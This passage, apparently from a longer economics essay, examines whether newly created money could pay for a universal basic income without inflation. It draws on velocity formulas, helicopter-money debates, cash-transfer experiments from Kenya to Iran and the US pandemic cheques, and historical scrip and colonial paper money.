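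Suppose a bank has 70 dollars of deposits, 20 dollars of reserves and 50 dollars of outstanding loans. To meet the new rule, it needs another 50 dollars of reserves, which the state could create and lend to it. From then on, the bank can't make a loan by typing a new deposit into the borrower's account. It must first find a saver willing to give up the money until the borrower repays it.

Base money and broad money would then be almost the same, and the state could create nearly all of the growth in the money supply. At 3 per cent growth, the monthly payment could rise from 50 dollars to 200.

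Borrowers and depositors would bear much of the cost. Banks would have to pay savers to lock their money away, so mortgages and business loans would probably become more expensive. Banks might also charge fees for ordinary accounts, because they could no longer lend out the money in them. In return, depositors would have no reason to rush to withdraw their money, because the bank would hold all of it.

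The ban would also be hard to enforce. Financial companies would try to offer accounts that work like money but fall outside the law, and the state's m would shrink as people moved into them. M2 already includes more than 2 trillion dollars in money market funds, which hold short-term debt and let savers withdraw at short notice. An extra 150 dollars a month is a modest gain from rebuilding the banking system.

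### When people spend faster or slower

If velocity grows at a rate v, the limit becomes:

m × ((1 + g)(1 + π) / (1 + v) − 1)

Suppose again that output grows by 3 per cent and prices are steady. If velocity also rises by 3 per cent, the state can't issue any new money. If velocity rises by 5 per cent, the state has to withdraw about 1,500 dollars per adult to stop prices from rising.

The formula can give a large payment in a slump. If frightened households hold on to their money and velocity falls by 10 per cent, the state can issue about 10 per cent of GDP, or 11,600 dollars per adult. Velocity has fallen by more than that, as in early 2020, when the velocity of M2 dropped by about a fifth within months. But if velocity returns to normal the next year, the state must take back money worth nearly 6 per cent of GDP through taxes or bond sales.

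The payments could also raise velocity if people expect them to cause inflation, because people try to hold less money when they expect it to lose value. In the model in *Helicopter money* (Reis and Tenreyro, 2022), the cash people hold for each dollar they spend is proportional to 1/√i, where i is the interest rate on bonds, unless interest rates are very low. If expected inflation pushes that rate from 4 to 16 per cent, people hold half as much cash per dollar of spending. If all money behaved this way, velocity would double, and so would prices if output and the money supply stayed the same.

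This reaction also limits how much the state can gain by tolerating inflation. Suppose output is constant, the real interest rate is 2 per cent and all money follows the same rule. At 2 per cent inflation, m is 0.7 and the state can issue 1.4 per cent of GDP a year. At 14 per cent inflation, m falls to 0.35 and the state can issue 4.9 per cent, which is only three and a half times as much for seven times the inflation.

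Economists disagree about how far to rely on velocity staying steady. Monetarists, such as Steve Hanke of Johns Hopkins University, see the money supply as the main cause of inflation. In the monetarist view, broad money determines total spending more than interest rates do (Fortune, 2025). Bernanke wrote in his Brookings article that interest rates appear to have a more stable link with the economy than the money supply does, which is why most central banks set a rate and let the quantity of money adjust.

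Critics of monetarism usually cite the years after the 2008 financial crisis, when the Federal Reserve's bond purchases increased base money more than fourfold but inflation stayed low. Hanke replies in Fortune (2022) that the theory works if economists measure money properly. This is a reasonable answer, because broad money grew far more slowly than base money in those years. The base-money figures in the table are therefore a poor guide to when prices will rise.

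In April 2026, Hanke argued that the jump in oil prices only appeared to explain American inflation, Fortune (2026) reported. Later figures roughly fit a monetarist explanation. M2 grew by 6 per cent over the year to October. If output grew by 3 per cent and velocity held steady, inflation would be about 3 per cent, not far below the actual 3.7 per cent. But one year of data can't show that money was the cause, since companies may also borrow more when oil and other supplies cost more, which adds to the money supply.

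### Friedman's helicopter

Giving everyone new money is often called "helicopter money", after a thought experiment that Milton Friedman published in 1969. A helicopter drops 1,000 dollars in notes on a community, and everybody is sure that this is "a unique event which will never be repeated". People now have more cash than they want to hold, so they try to spend the extra. But whatever one person spends, another receives, so the community still has all the notes. If it can't produce more goods, prices rise until people are content to hold the larger sum.

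In Friedman's thought experiment, a helicopter drops money once and everyone believes it will never happen again. A UBI funded with new money is paid every month, so people can expect more new money and have a reason to spend what they have before it loses value.

Bernanke's 2016 proposal keeps the drops rare by dividing the decision between two institutions. Congress would create a special Treasury account at the Federal Reserve, and only the Fed's interest-rate committee could add money to it. The committee would add money when it judged that interest rates alone couldn't restore employment and inflation to their targets. Congress would then choose how to spend the money, or leave it unspent. After a deadline, the Fed could take back what remained.

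The division is meant to stop politicians from printing money whenever they want to spend more. It also makes the account unsuitable as the main source of a UBI, because Bernanke expects the account to be empty almost all the time. In his example of a 100-billion-dollar programme, half goes to a one-time tax rebate, which would come to about 185 dollars per adult. The account could instead top up a tax-funded UBI when spending in the economy is too weak.

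Bernanke adds that such a programme could do harm if weak productivity is causing slow growth, since output is then limited by supply rather than demand. The same would be true if AI destroyed jobs before it increased output.

### The interest bill

Borio, Disyatat and Zabai (2016), in *Helicopter Money*, argue that issuing money is not cheaper than borrowing. If the Treasury sends out 650 billion dollars in cheques, banks gain the same amount of reserves. Banks as a group can't get rid of these reserves, because lending them only moves them from one bank to another. If reserves earn nothing, banks with more than they need compete to lend the excess, which drives the overnight interest rate to zero.

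A central bank that wants a higher interest rate, perhaps to control inflation, can pay interest on the reserves, which costs the state about as much as borrowing the money would have. Its other option is to make banks hold the extra reserves without interest, which is a tax on banks that they may pass on to customers. Borio and his co-authors conclude that the money is free only if interest rates stay at zero forever.

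At an interest rate of 4 per cent, 650 billion dollars of reserves would cost the state 26 billion a year. If it issued the same amount every year for ten years, the annual interest would reach 260 billion, equal to two-fifths of each year's cheques.

Bernanke accepts that issuing money saves little at first, and suggests a permanent levy on banks to recover the interest. In this example the levy would be 26 billion dollars a year. At an interest rate of 4 per cent, a promise to pay that for ever is worth 650 billion today, the full amount of the cheques, so the levy is a tax that pays for the UBI in instalments, even though the annual amount looks small.

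He also expected the problem to shrink in the long run, when banks would have fewer reserves and the Fed could pay less interest on them. Ten years later, in October 2026, banks still held almost $3 trillion of reserves, according to Federal Reserve figures.

If the central bank also creates the money to pay interest, that money adds to the same total as the cheques. Suppose output grows by 3 per cent a year, prices are steady, and the state eventually pays 2 per cent interest on the whole money supply, nearly all of which began as cheques. It can issue 2.1 per cent of GDP a year, but interest takes 1.4 per cent. That leaves 0.7 per cent for the cheques, or about 67 dollars a month per adult. If the interest rate were higher than the growth rate, nothing would be left.

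Banknotes avoid this cost because they pay no interest, but the state can't choose how many of them people keep. People deposit the notes they don't want, and the notes become reserves. Cash in circulation grew by 69 billion dollars in the year to October 2026, or about 260 dollars per adult.

In *Helicopter money*, Borio and Disyatat (2016) also fear that the central bank would lose control of interest rates. They argue that one drop of money would probably have only a temporary effect, so governments would be drawn into repeating it on a large scale. The central bank would then come under pressure to keep rates at zero because the government couldn't afford higher ones. A monthly UBI would create this pressure from the start.

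Interest on reserves can also stop new money from raising prices. Reis and Tenreyro find that handing out new money changes neither prices nor output if three conditions hold: people and banks already hold as much of that kind of money as they want, the central bank can still adjust interest rates to meet its inflation target, and the handout doesn't redistribute lifetime income. A UBI would normally violate the last condition, because it moves income to people who spend most of what they get.

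The central bank could still keep prices steady by raising interest rates until other people spent less. A UBI larger than the formula allows may therefore lead to expensive mortgages and cancelled investments instead of inflation.

### The growth that would make Musk right

Musk's condition, that output must grow faster than money, closely resembles Friedman's well-known statement that inflation can only come from "a more rapid increase in the quantity of money than in output". Hanke often cites this line, according to Fortune (2022). A strict monetarist can therefore accept Musk's reasoning and still reject his growth forecast.

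Hanke rejects the abundance that Musk expects. According to TechSpot, he told Business Insider that the idea of AI leaving most people unemployed is a fantasy. He thinks AI is too expensive to replace most workers, or to become a free machine that makes money unnecessary. If he is right, g will stay close to its usual range and new money will fund very little. But the cost of using AI for a given task has fallen quickly, so its current cost is better evidence that abundance will come slowly than that it will never come.

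A UBI costing 11 per cent of GDP would pay each adult a little over 1,000 dollars a month. For money creation to fund it without inflation, output would have to grow by almost 16 per cent a year, even if the state created all the new money and paid no interest on it. China grew by about 10 per cent a year in its fastest decades. If banks kept creating their present share of money, output would have to grow by about 61 per cent a year.

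Paying every adult a universal high income of 50,000 dollars straight away would take about 44 per cent of GDP. Output would have to grow by 62 per cent in a single year for the state to issue that much money without raising prices. At Musk's forecast of 25.9 per cent growth a year, the state could pay this income later, because the amount it can issue each year rises with the size of the economy. The table assumes that prices, velocity and the number of adults stay the same, and that the state pays no interest on the new money. In the table, growth falls back to 3 per cent in year 11.

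| | GDP per adult at the start of the year | Yearly payment if the state creates all new money | Yearly payment if banks keep their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | $115,000 | $20,800 | $5,400 |
| Year 5 | $288,000 | $52,300 | $13,400 |
| Year 10 | $912,000 | $165,300 | $42,500 |
| Year 11 | $1,148,000 | $24,100 | $6,200 |

If output really grew tenfold in ten years, Musk could be right that new money would pay for a high income without inflation. The payment would be smallest at the start, when people were losing their jobs. It would also depend on continued rapid growth. When growth slows in year 11, the largest payment that keeps prices steady falls by 85 per cent, even though the economy is richer than ever, because the state can issue new money only to match new output. To keep sending 165,300 dollars, the state would have to raise most of the money through taxes or from assets it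 owned.

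## What large cash payments have done to prices

The limits in the previous section apply if output is fixed, but people may produce more when customers have more to spend. Charities and governments have sometimes handed out enough cash for economists to measure how much more. Prices barely moved where sellers could easily increase supply, and rose where they couldn't.

### Kenyan villages with time to spare

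The most careful evidence comes from western Kenya, where Egger, Haushofer and colleagues (2022) studied 653 villages with about 300,000 inhabitants for *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers*. Between 2014 and 2017, the charity GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 each to more than 10,500 poor households, in three instalments over eight months. That was three-quarters of what a recipient household spent in a year. Households qualified if they lived under a thatched roof, as about a third did.

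Shops charge recipients and their neighbours the same prices, so the researchers had to compare whole places. They chose at random which villages would get the money. Because people also shop in the next village, the researchers gave money to two-thirds of the villages in some clusters and one-third in others. In the 12 months when payments were highest, they came to about 16 per cent of a year's local output in the villages that got them.

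The researchers gathered more than 320,000 price quotes for 70 products. On average, the payments raised prices by 0.1 per cent. Even in the month when the most money reached the area around a market, the estimated rise was 0.4 per cent, and the true rise was very unlikely to have been more than 1 per cent.

Local output grew by about 2.5 dollars for every dollar GiveDirectly handed out, a ratio economists call a multiplier. It can exceed one because a recipient who buys a table pays a carpenter, who then buys maize from a farmer, who spends the money again. Eighteen months after the payments began, households that had received nothing were spending 13 per cent more than they otherwise would have, mainly because they earned more in wages. The 2.5 estimate is imprecise, though, and the true multiplier could be below one.

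The villages produced more without using noticeably more land, labour or machinery. Egger and colleagues suggest this was possible because many businesses had time to spare. The average business outside farming had only 1.9 customers an hour, and the typical shop or workshop was run by its owner alone. A miller who spends half the day waiting for grain can grind more of it without hiring anyone. These businesses were like the bakers with too few customers in the bread economy.

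One of the researchers, Paul Niehaus, co-founded GiveDirectly, but the team chose villages at random and published its analysis plans in advance, which left less room for bias. A bigger problem with applying the result to a UBI is that outside donors supplied the money, so the villagers didn't have to pay for it. The money also came to less than 0.1 per cent of Kenya's output, too little for the central bank to react.

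### Food boxes in Mexico and eggs in the Philippines

J-PAL's *The Price Effects of Cash Versus In-Kind Transfers in Mexico* describes an experiment in 208 villages in southern Mexico between 2003 and 2005. Some villages received boxes of food by truck, some received cash of the same value, and some received nothing. Both kinds of aid let people afford more food, but only the boxes brought more food into the village.

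Cunha, De Giorgi and Jayachandran (2019), in *The Price Effects of Cash Versus In-Kind Transfers*, found that food prices were significantly lower in villages that received boxes of food than in those that received cash. Compared with villages that received nothing, prices fell by about 4 per cent with the boxes and hardly changed with the cash. The effects were larger in remote villages, where few traders compete and supplies cost more to bring in.

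Cash payments to poor households in the Philippines harmed some people who did not receive them. In *Cash Transfers, Food Prices, and Nutrition Impacts on Ineligible Children*, Filmer, Friedman and colleagues (2023) compared villages chosen at random for the government's Pantawid programme with villages that had to wait. They found that the payments raised the prices of perishable foods such as fresh eggs and fish in some markets, but not the prices of rice or packaged food. Rice is easier to transport between markets than fish, which spoils, or eggs, which break.

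Families outside the programme had to pay the higher prices without extra income. Stunting (being too short for one's age because of poor nutrition) rose by 11 percentage points among their young children, from roughly 32 to 43 per cent. The effect remained two and a half years after the programme began, so local farmers had not raised enough extra hens or fish to reverse it.

A universal payment would have given these families money too, but it would also have increased the number of people trying to buy the same eggs. *Universal Cash Transfers and Inflation* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022) reports that egg prices rose by 6 to 8 per cent in villages where nearly every household received the money, although on average the programme had no significant effect on prices.

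In trials in Lesotho, Malawi, Zambia and Zimbabwe, payments worth 17 to 27 per cent of a village's consumption did not raise the price of a standard basket of goods. An earlier Mexican programme left the prices of 31 of 36 foods unchanged, and eggs were again among the exceptions.

### Iran's payment to almost everyone

Iran came closer than any other country to a national UBI. In December 2010 the government doubled the price of bread and raised energy prices to between three and nine times their previous level. In return, it began paying 455,000 rials (about 45 dollars) a month per person. It had planned to pay only poorer people but couldn't find a reliable way to identify them. About 95 per cent of the population soon received the money.

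Iran paid a family of four about 60 per cent of the minimum wage, according to *Iran's Subsidy Reform from Promise to Disappointment* (Salehi-Isfahani, 2014). The government meant to fund the payments from higher energy prices, but the payments exceeded the new revenue by about a third, and it printed money to cover the difference. In the Iranian year that ended in March 2013, it collected about 303 trillion rials and paid out 413 trillion, a gap of about 1.1 per cent of GDP.

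Inflation in Iran averaged 15 to 20 per cent a year in the two decades before the reform. In the three months afterwards, it jumped to an annual rate of 40 per cent as companies passed on their higher fuel costs, and then fell back. It surged twice more as international sanctions halved Iran's oil exports and the rial collapsed. By 2014, prices were 120 per cent higher than when the reform began.

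The printed money added to this inflation, but Salehi-Isfahani doesn't estimate by how much. The government was also printing money for a housing programme, which cost nearly twice as much as the combined shortfall on the cash payments. Sanctions and higher fuel prices also contributed, so we can't use Iran's experience to work out how much inflation a given amount of new money causes.

Iran's monthly payment of 455,000 rials wasn't indexed to inflation, and in 2014 it bought only as much as 207,000 rials had in December 2010. To keep up, the government would have had to pay about a million rials a month, which would have raised the yearly cost from 413 trillion rials to roughly 909 trillion. Parliament had frozen energy prices, so the revenue from them would have covered only a third of the higher amount. Printing the rest would have pushed prices up further, and the payment would have had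 to rise again.

President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad nevertheless promised to increase the payments fivefold. He didn't, and the amount stayed mostly unchanged for five years, according to the Economic Research Forum, a research network based in Cairo.

The payments still helped the poor before inflation eroded them. Salehi-Isfahani found that the share of Iranians living on less than five dollars a day, adjusted for local prices, fell from 10.2 per cent in 2009 to 5.1 per cent in 2012, though the economy was in trouble. The government might have preserved more of that gain by starting with a payment the new revenue could cover.

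### Veterans' cheques and Alaska's dividend

The effect of national payments on prices in a rich country is hard to measure because governments usually send cheques during recessions, when weak spending is already holding prices down. In *The Macroeconomic Effect of Stimulus Checks*, Guerreiro, Hazell and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by studying American payments that were unrelated to the state of the economy.

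The largest payout came in January 1950, when the US government returned surplus life insurance premiums to veterans of the Second World War because fewer of them had died than it had expected. About 35 per cent of adult men qualified. The average payment was worth about 2,500 dollars in 2025 money, and the total came to 4.3 per cent of that quarter's GDP, or a little over 1 per cent of a year's. The insurance fund raised the cash by redeeming its government bonds with the Treasury, which borrowed to pay for them.

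Guerreiro and colleagues combined this episode with other payments to veterans and one-off Social Security payments, about two dozen in all. A year after a typical payment, consumer spending was about 1 per cent higher than it would otherwise have been. GDP rose by about 1.5 per cent at its peak. Consumer prices rose by about 0.5 per cent, too little to distinguish from chance. Interest rates hardly changed, so the central bank does not seem to have kept prices down by reducing other people's spending.

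This is the best evidence that a national payment can raise output in a rich country without much inflation. But the payments were small compared with a UBI. The economy was also recovering from a recession in January 1950, and 6.5 per cent of the workforce was unemployed, so companies had room to expand.

Alaska's yearly dividend from its oil fund should be a better test, because nearly everyone in the state has received it since 1982. Jones and Marinescu looked for a mix of other states whose prices had moved like Alaska's before the dividend began, so that they could treat later differences as the effect of the payment. But American inflation was falling fast just as the dividend started, and no mix of states matched Alaska well. The results suggest higher prices, but the margin of error is so wide that the true effect could be zero.

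### The pandemic cheques

In 2020 and 2021 the American government sent three rounds of cheques, worth up to 1,200, 600 and 1,400 dollars per adult. Households received more than 472 million payments totalling 803 billion dollars, according to Fortune (2023). The government's response also included larger unemployment benefits and aid to businesses. Bernanke and Blanchard (2023), in *What Caused the U.S. Pandemic-Era Inflation?*, put the main relief packages at about 15 per cent of GDP in 2020 and another 8 per cent in 2021.

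The government borrowed the money, but the Federal Reserve was creating new money to buy government bonds at the same time, so the effect on the money supply was much like that of issuing new money. Broad money grew by about 40 per cent between February 2020 and March 2022, while real output grew by only about 4 per cent. If money had changed hands as often as before, prices would have risen by about 35 per cent. They rose by only about 11 per cent because people left much of the new money in their bank accounts. Prices kept rising quickly for the rest of 2022, even though the money supply had stopped growing.

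In *Why Is U.S. Inflation Higher than in Other Countries?* (2022), Liu, Rivera-Reyes and two colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco compared the United States with nine other rich countries to estimate how much the support added to inflation. The other countries had faced many of the same supply problems but had mostly given households less. During 2021, inflation excluding food and energy rose from below 2 per cent to above 4 per cent in the United States, and from about 1 to 2.5 per cent in the other countries.

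In "Why Is U.S. Inflation Higher than in Other Countries?" (2022), researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco estimated that pandemic support had added about 3 percentage points to American inflation by the end of 2021. Their estimate was at the high end of the research at that time, and it is very uncertain because they had only a short period to study. They also warned that without the support the economy might have fallen into deflation, which would have been harder to manage.

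Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis reached a similar figure, Fortune reported. They estimated that government stimulus accounted for 2.6 percentage points of the 7.9 per cent inflation in the year to February 2022. Both estimates cover more than the cheques, which made up less than half of the support to households.

Bernanke and Blanchard divided up the causes of inflation differently, using a model in which wages depend on how hard it is for employers to find workers, and prices depend on wages, energy, food and shortages of particular goods. They attributed most of the surge to energy, food and shortages. Difficulty finding workers explained little of the inflation at first, but its effect lasted longer.

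The cheques may have caused some of the inflation that seems to come from supply problems. Bernanke and Blanchard say that strong demand helped to raise commodity prices and create the shortages. They measured shortages by how often Americans searched Google for the word "shortage". People make such searches when factories produce less, but also when customers order more than factories can make. The model therefore can't separate the effect of the cheques from the effect of broken supply chains.

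Both supply and demand affected the car market. American car production had recovered to a rate of 11.7 million vehicles a year by July 2020, but a shortage of computer chips pushed it below 9 million by the autumn of 2021. Meanwhile, people were avoiding restaurants and travel and buying goods instead, and the share of consumer spending on durable goods, such as cars and furniture, rose from about 10 to 13 per cent.

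When people switch from services to goods, the average price can rise because goods prices go up more than service prices fall. A car factory without enough chips can't build more cars, so extra orders raise the price. A restaurant with empty tables still has to pay for ingredients and staff, so it may serve fewer meals without cutting its prices much.

A more recent study of the car market found that government payments played a much smaller role. According to the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago, the researchers compared neighbourhoods that received more money with those that received less. The payments led people to buy 5.5 million more vehicles between 2020 and 2022, an increase of 3.2 per cent. But the payments accounted for less than 20 per cent of the rise in car prices, and only about 3 per cent in the researchers' preferred model. Many people who bought a new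 car traded in an old one, which increased the supply of used cars.

The sales figures come from actual purchases, but the price figures depend on an assumption about how easily carmakers can increase production. If increasing production is harder, the same payments raise prices more and sales less in the model. Given the chip shortage, the estimate of 3 per cent may be too low. Even so, the result is a reason to doubt that the cheques were the main cause of higher car prices.

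Home buyers faced a similar shortage, because builders can't add many houses in a year. *Fiscal Stimulus Payments, Housing Demand, and House Price Inflation* (Lin, 2025) compared American cities and found a strong link between pandemic payments and the housing boom.

Payments may also change how people shop. The Minneapolis Fed describes a model by the economists Simon Mongey and Michael Waugh in which poorer households become less sensitive to prices after receiving money. Shops can then charge more for what those households buy, even if nothing is in short supply. A UBI could have the same effect, since it would change the budgets of the poorest people most.

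### When prices rise

The table compares the cases. The sizes are only roughly comparable, because researchers measured some payments against local income and others against national output.

| Payment | Size | Source of the money | Could sellers supply more? | Effect on prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya, 2014–2017 | 16% of local output at the peak | Outside donors | Yes | Up 0.1% |
| Mexico, 2003–2005 (cash) | 8% of village income | Government | Mostly, but less easily in remote villages | Almost none |
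| Philippines, from 2009 | 15% of village income | Government | Rice yes, fresh eggs and fish no | Eggs up 6–8% where nearly everyone was paid |
| American veterans, 1950 | About 1% of a year's GDP | Borrowing | Yes | Up about 0.5% after similar payments, possibly by chance |
| Iran, from 2010 | About 4% of GDP in 2012–13 | Energy revenue and new money | No, sanctions disrupted industry | Up 120% by 2014, with several causes |
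| United States, 2020–2021 (all support) | 15% of GDP, then 8% | Borrowing, with central bank bond purchases | Often not | About 3 points added to inflation by the end of 2021 |

The size of the payments alone doesn't explain their effect on prices. Relative to the local economy, the Kenyan payments were as large as the American relief packages of 2020, yet they had almost no effect on prices. Kenyan businesses could serve more customers, while American carmakers were held up by a shortage of chips.

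The effect on prices also depends on how widely the money is paid. If one village gets cash, traders can bring in goods from places that didn't, but if a whole country gets it, the extra goods have to come from its own producers or from abroad. In 2021 imports helped less than usual because ports were congested and foreign factories were also short of parts. A small trial will therefore tend to understate how much a national UBI would raise prices, especially for goods that can't be brought in from elsewhere.

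These six cases also differ in many other ways, including how long the payments lasted and what else was happening at the time. They support the idea that whether prices rise depends on supply, but they don't provide a formula for predicting inflation.

### The untested case

Nobody has tested a permanent national UBI funded with new money while output is growing very fast. Iran's payments were regular and nearly universal, but the government printed only about a quarter of the money, and the economy was in crisis. Alaska's dividend is permanent, but it is paid from investment returns. The American pandemic cheques averaged less than 2 per cent of GDP a year over two years, whereas a UBI of 1,000 dollars a month would cost about 11 per cent of GDP every year.

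A permanent payment could also change what people expect. GiveDirectly told Kenyan households that the payments would end, so shopkeepers had little reason to expect prices to keep rising. The experiment therefore can't show how much faster people would spend if they expected new money every month.

Very fast growth could have the opposite effect. If AI companies had machines idle for lack of customers, they would be like the Kenyan millers. But while data centre operators are still bidding up the price of chips and electricity, the industry is more like the American carmakers of 2021.

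## What gives state-issued scrip its value

Scrip consists of tokens or notes with no value of their own that people accept because the issuer, or some group, will take them for goods, services or taxes. The dollars that Musk wants to send people resemble scrip in this respect. They have no use of their own, and people accept them because shops take them for goods and the government takes them for taxes.

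A hypothetical state store sells 1,000 baskets of food a week. Every Monday the state gives out 1,000 tickets, and the store destroys each ticket it receives. If the store charges the highest price at which it sells every basket, a basket costs one ticket. Each change in the table comes on top of the ones above it.

| | Tickets people try to spend | Baskets | Price if the store adjusts it | Result if the price stays at one ticket |
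|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 ticket | Everything sells |
| The state doubles the tickets | 2,000 | 1,000 | 2 tickets | Queues, with 1,000 tickets left over |
| The state also doubles the baskets | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1 ticket | Everything sells |
| People save 500 tickets | 1,500 | 2,000 | 0.75 tickets | 500 baskets unsold |
| People spend those savings a week later | 2,500 | 2,000 | 1.25 tickets | Queues, with 500 tickets left over |

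As in the bread economy, doubling the tickets halves what each one buys unless the supply of goods doubles too. Fixing the price hides this loss but doesn't prevent it. A ticket still officially buys a basket, but half the tickets buy nothing, and the food goes to people who can queue the longest or who know the manager. If the state keeps issuing 2,000 tickets a week for 1,000 baskets, the number of unspent tickets grows by 1,000 each week.

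The state can change the value of a ticket by changing how many it gives out or what it gives in return for them. For example, it can accept a ticket as tax payment instead of exchanging it for food. Suppose it goes back to 1,000 tickets and 1,000 baskets, but also collects 200 tickets a week in tax. Only 800 tickets reach the store, so the price of a basket falls to 0.8 tickets. Tickets would keep some value even if the state closed the store, because people who owed them in tax would bake bread or cut hair for people with tickets to spare.

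This control can also be dangerous for people who have no other income. Distillations' *Greenbacks, Chits, and Scrip* describes how American mining companies lent their workers scrip that only the company store would take. Many companies refused to exchange it for an equal sum in dollars. Such a company could reduce the value of its scrip by raising the store's prices. A state that paid a UBI in tickets for its own store could do the same.

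### The babysitters of Capitol Hill

*Monetary Theory and the Great Capitol Hill Baby Sitting Co-op Crisis* (Sweeney and Sweeney, 1977) describes a real scrip system that suffered both a slump and a shortage. Joan and Richard Sweeney had belonged to a co-operative in Washington, D.C., whose members looked after each other's children. By the early 1970s it had more than 200 families. One unit of scrip paid for half an hour of babysitting. A new family received 40 units and had to return 40 when it left. Each family also paid 28 units a year towards running the co-op, but the administrators didn't spend them all.

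A four-hour evening out cost eight units, so 40 units covered five evenings. Many families wanted a larger reserve, so they stayed at home and offered to babysit, but a family could earn scrip only if another family went out. If 200 families had 8,000 units between them, no amount of saving could raise the average above 40. The co-op fell into a recession, with plenty of willing babysitters and hardly any work for them.

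The administrators first tried new rules, which didn't help. They then gave each new family 60 units but still asked for only 40 back when a family left. The extra scrip got people going out again, but the policy kept adding scrip after the shortage had ended. If 40 of the 200 families left each year and 40 new ones joined, the supply would grow by 800 units a year, or 10 per cent of the original amount, with no more babysitters than before.

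The price was "constitutionally pegged" at one unit per half hour, according to a passage from the article that *boom and bust* (Catherine, 2011) reproduces. Sitters couldn't ask for two, so members had plenty of scrip but couldn't find a sitter. Few saw this as a problem with money, and most blamed other members for not doing their share.

The co-op's experience supports Howlett's idea of raising a basic income only while the economy has spare capacity. But Howlett would stop raising it when prices rise, and the co-op couldn't use that signal because its price was fixed. A government that capped prices while it sent out cheques would have to watch for queues and waiting lists instead.

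The Soviet Union had this problem on a far larger scale. The state set most shop prices, and in the late 1980s people's incomes grew much faster than the supply of things to buy. Families built up savings they couldn't spend, which economists call a monetary overhang. When Russia freed most prices in January 1992, they more than tripled within a month. The government and central bank kept creating money that year, so the overhang explains only part of the inflation that followed. But people who had saved for years found that their roubles had been worth much less than the official prices implied.

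### Paper money in early America

American governments have issued scrip in several ways, and the results depended heavily on how they took it back.

Pennsylvania issued its first notes in 1723, when it had about 35,000 inhabitants and foreign trade had drained its gold and silver coins. The economist Farley Grubb describes how landowners borrowed notes from the colony against their land and repaid the loans in notes. People could also use the notes to pay taxes. A farmer who couldn't get enough notes might lose the farm, so somebody was always willing to sell goods for them.

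Benjamin Franklin, who later printed the notes, argued in 1729 that this system would keep their number about right. If notes were scarce, people would borrow more of them. If there were too many and they lost value, landowners would buy them cheaply to pay off their mortgages, taking them out of circulation. However, land is worth more notes when notes lose value, so landowners could also borrow more against it. Pennsylvania prevented excessive borrowing by limiting the size of each issue.

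The American Scholar's *How to Pay for What We Need* cites Depression-era research by the economist Richard Lester. He found that prices in Pennsylvania were steadier in the 52 years before the American Revolution than American prices were in any later 50-year period.

Colonies also printed notes to pay for wars, and usually passed taxes at the same time to withdraw the notes, typically in equal shares each year. *Is Paper Money Just Paper Money?* (Grubb, 2012) treats most of these notes as bonds that paid no interest. If people could earn 6 per cent a year elsewhere, a note redeemable for 100 silver dollars in five years was worth about 75. Two notes with the same face value could therefore be worth different amounts.

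Grubb reports that economists have found little or no link between the number of notes and prices in the colonies south of New England. One possible reason is that the notes replaced coins, so the total amount of money changed less than the amount of paper. Another is that people trusted the issuers. The Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland's *Paper Money and Inflation in Colonial America* (2015) concludes that an issuer has a lot of leeway as long as people believe it can keep the currency under control.

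The Continental dollar lost public trust. Between 1775 and 1779 Congress issued notes with a face value of 200 million dollars to pay for the War of Independence. It promised to redeem them in silver or gold at fixed dates, but it had no power to tax and depended on the states to collect the money, which they seldom did.

Grubb (2011), in *The Continental Dollar*, argues that Congress's notes lost little value before 1779, apart from the normal discount for having to wait for redemption. In 1779 and 1780 Congress changed the redemption dates in a way that would have required unrealistically high taxes, and the notes' value collapsed. Historians usually blame the collapse on Congress printing too many notes, but fewer were circulating when their value plummeted than before, according to Journal of the American Revolution's *The Continental Dollar* (2024), a review of Grubb's later book.

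That is strong evidence that quantity alone doesn't explain the collapse, but Grubb may understate the earlier losses. Congress later estimated that a silver dollar cost four paper dollars by September 1778. At 6 per cent interest, waiting alone would reduce a note to a quarter of its face value only if redemption were 24 years away. People probably also allowed for the risk that Britain would win or that Congress would never pay.

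Franklin described the loss as a tax on holding money, which people paid according to how long they kept each note. If prices rose by 10 per cent in a month, somebody who held 100 dollars throughout lost about nine dollars' worth of goods.

Unlike Congress during the Revolution, the Union had the power to tax during the Civil War. From 1862 it printed notes called greenbacks, which it accepted for most taxes but not for import duties. The historian James McPherson, quoted in *The American Scholar*, credits a broad tax law of July 1862 with absorbing much of the inflationary pressure. The Union eventually raised 50 per cent more from taxes than from printing. Prices still rose by 80 per cent during the war, although Brown claims in *Project Hamilton, ECASH, and the Quest for a Privacy-Protected Digital Dollar* that greenbacks "stabilized prices".

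The Confederacy taxed much less and promised to pay its noteholders only if it won. Its prices rose by about 9,000 per cent, and by the end of the war a cake of soap could cost 50 Confederate dollars, according to Distillations.

| Notes | How they entered circulation | What the issuer offered for them | What happened to prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania, from 1723 | Mainly loans secured on land | Repayment of those loans, and taxes | Fairly steady for about 50 years |
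| Continental dollars, 1775–1779 | War spending | Silver or gold at later dates, from taxes the states seldom collected | Rose sharply as the notes collapsed |
| Greenbacks, from 1862 | War spending | Most taxes, and gold from 1879 | Up 80% during the war |
| Confederate notes | War spending | Payment after a Southern victory | Up about 9,000% during the war |

War disrupted production in three of these cases, especially in the South, so the notes didn't cause all the inflation. But the two currencies whose issuers could reliably collect what people owed them held their value far better than the two whose issuers couldn't.

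### Taxes, scarcity and expected surpluses

Economists have three main explanations for why people value state-issued scrip. The German economist Georg Friedrich Knapp argued in *The State Theory of Money* (1905) that money is whatever the state accepts in payment. Abba Lerner made a similar argument in 1947.

The American investor Warren Mosler illustrates this with his business cards. He offers them to an audience in return for cleaning the room, and nobody is interested. When he asks the audience to imagine an armed guard at the door who won't let anyone leave without a card, they want to clean.

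The value of the cards also depends on how many there are. If there are 100 people in the room and Mosler has handed out only 50 cards, those without a card will work hard to get one. If he throws 500 cards into the air, nobody needs to clean anything to get one. People need only 100 cards to pay the tax, so it gives the other 400 no value unless people expect the guard to come back.

Monetarists emphasise scarcity, which can help notes keep their value even after their issuer has disowned them. In 1993 Iraq's government withdrew its old banknotes, known as Swiss dinars, but people in the Kurdish north continued to use them. Nobody could print more of them, while Saddam Hussein's government printed its new notes freely. When Iraq replaced both currencies in 2003, one Swiss dinar was worth 150 of the new dinars. Scarcity explains only part of that value, because people also believed a future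 government would honour the old notes.

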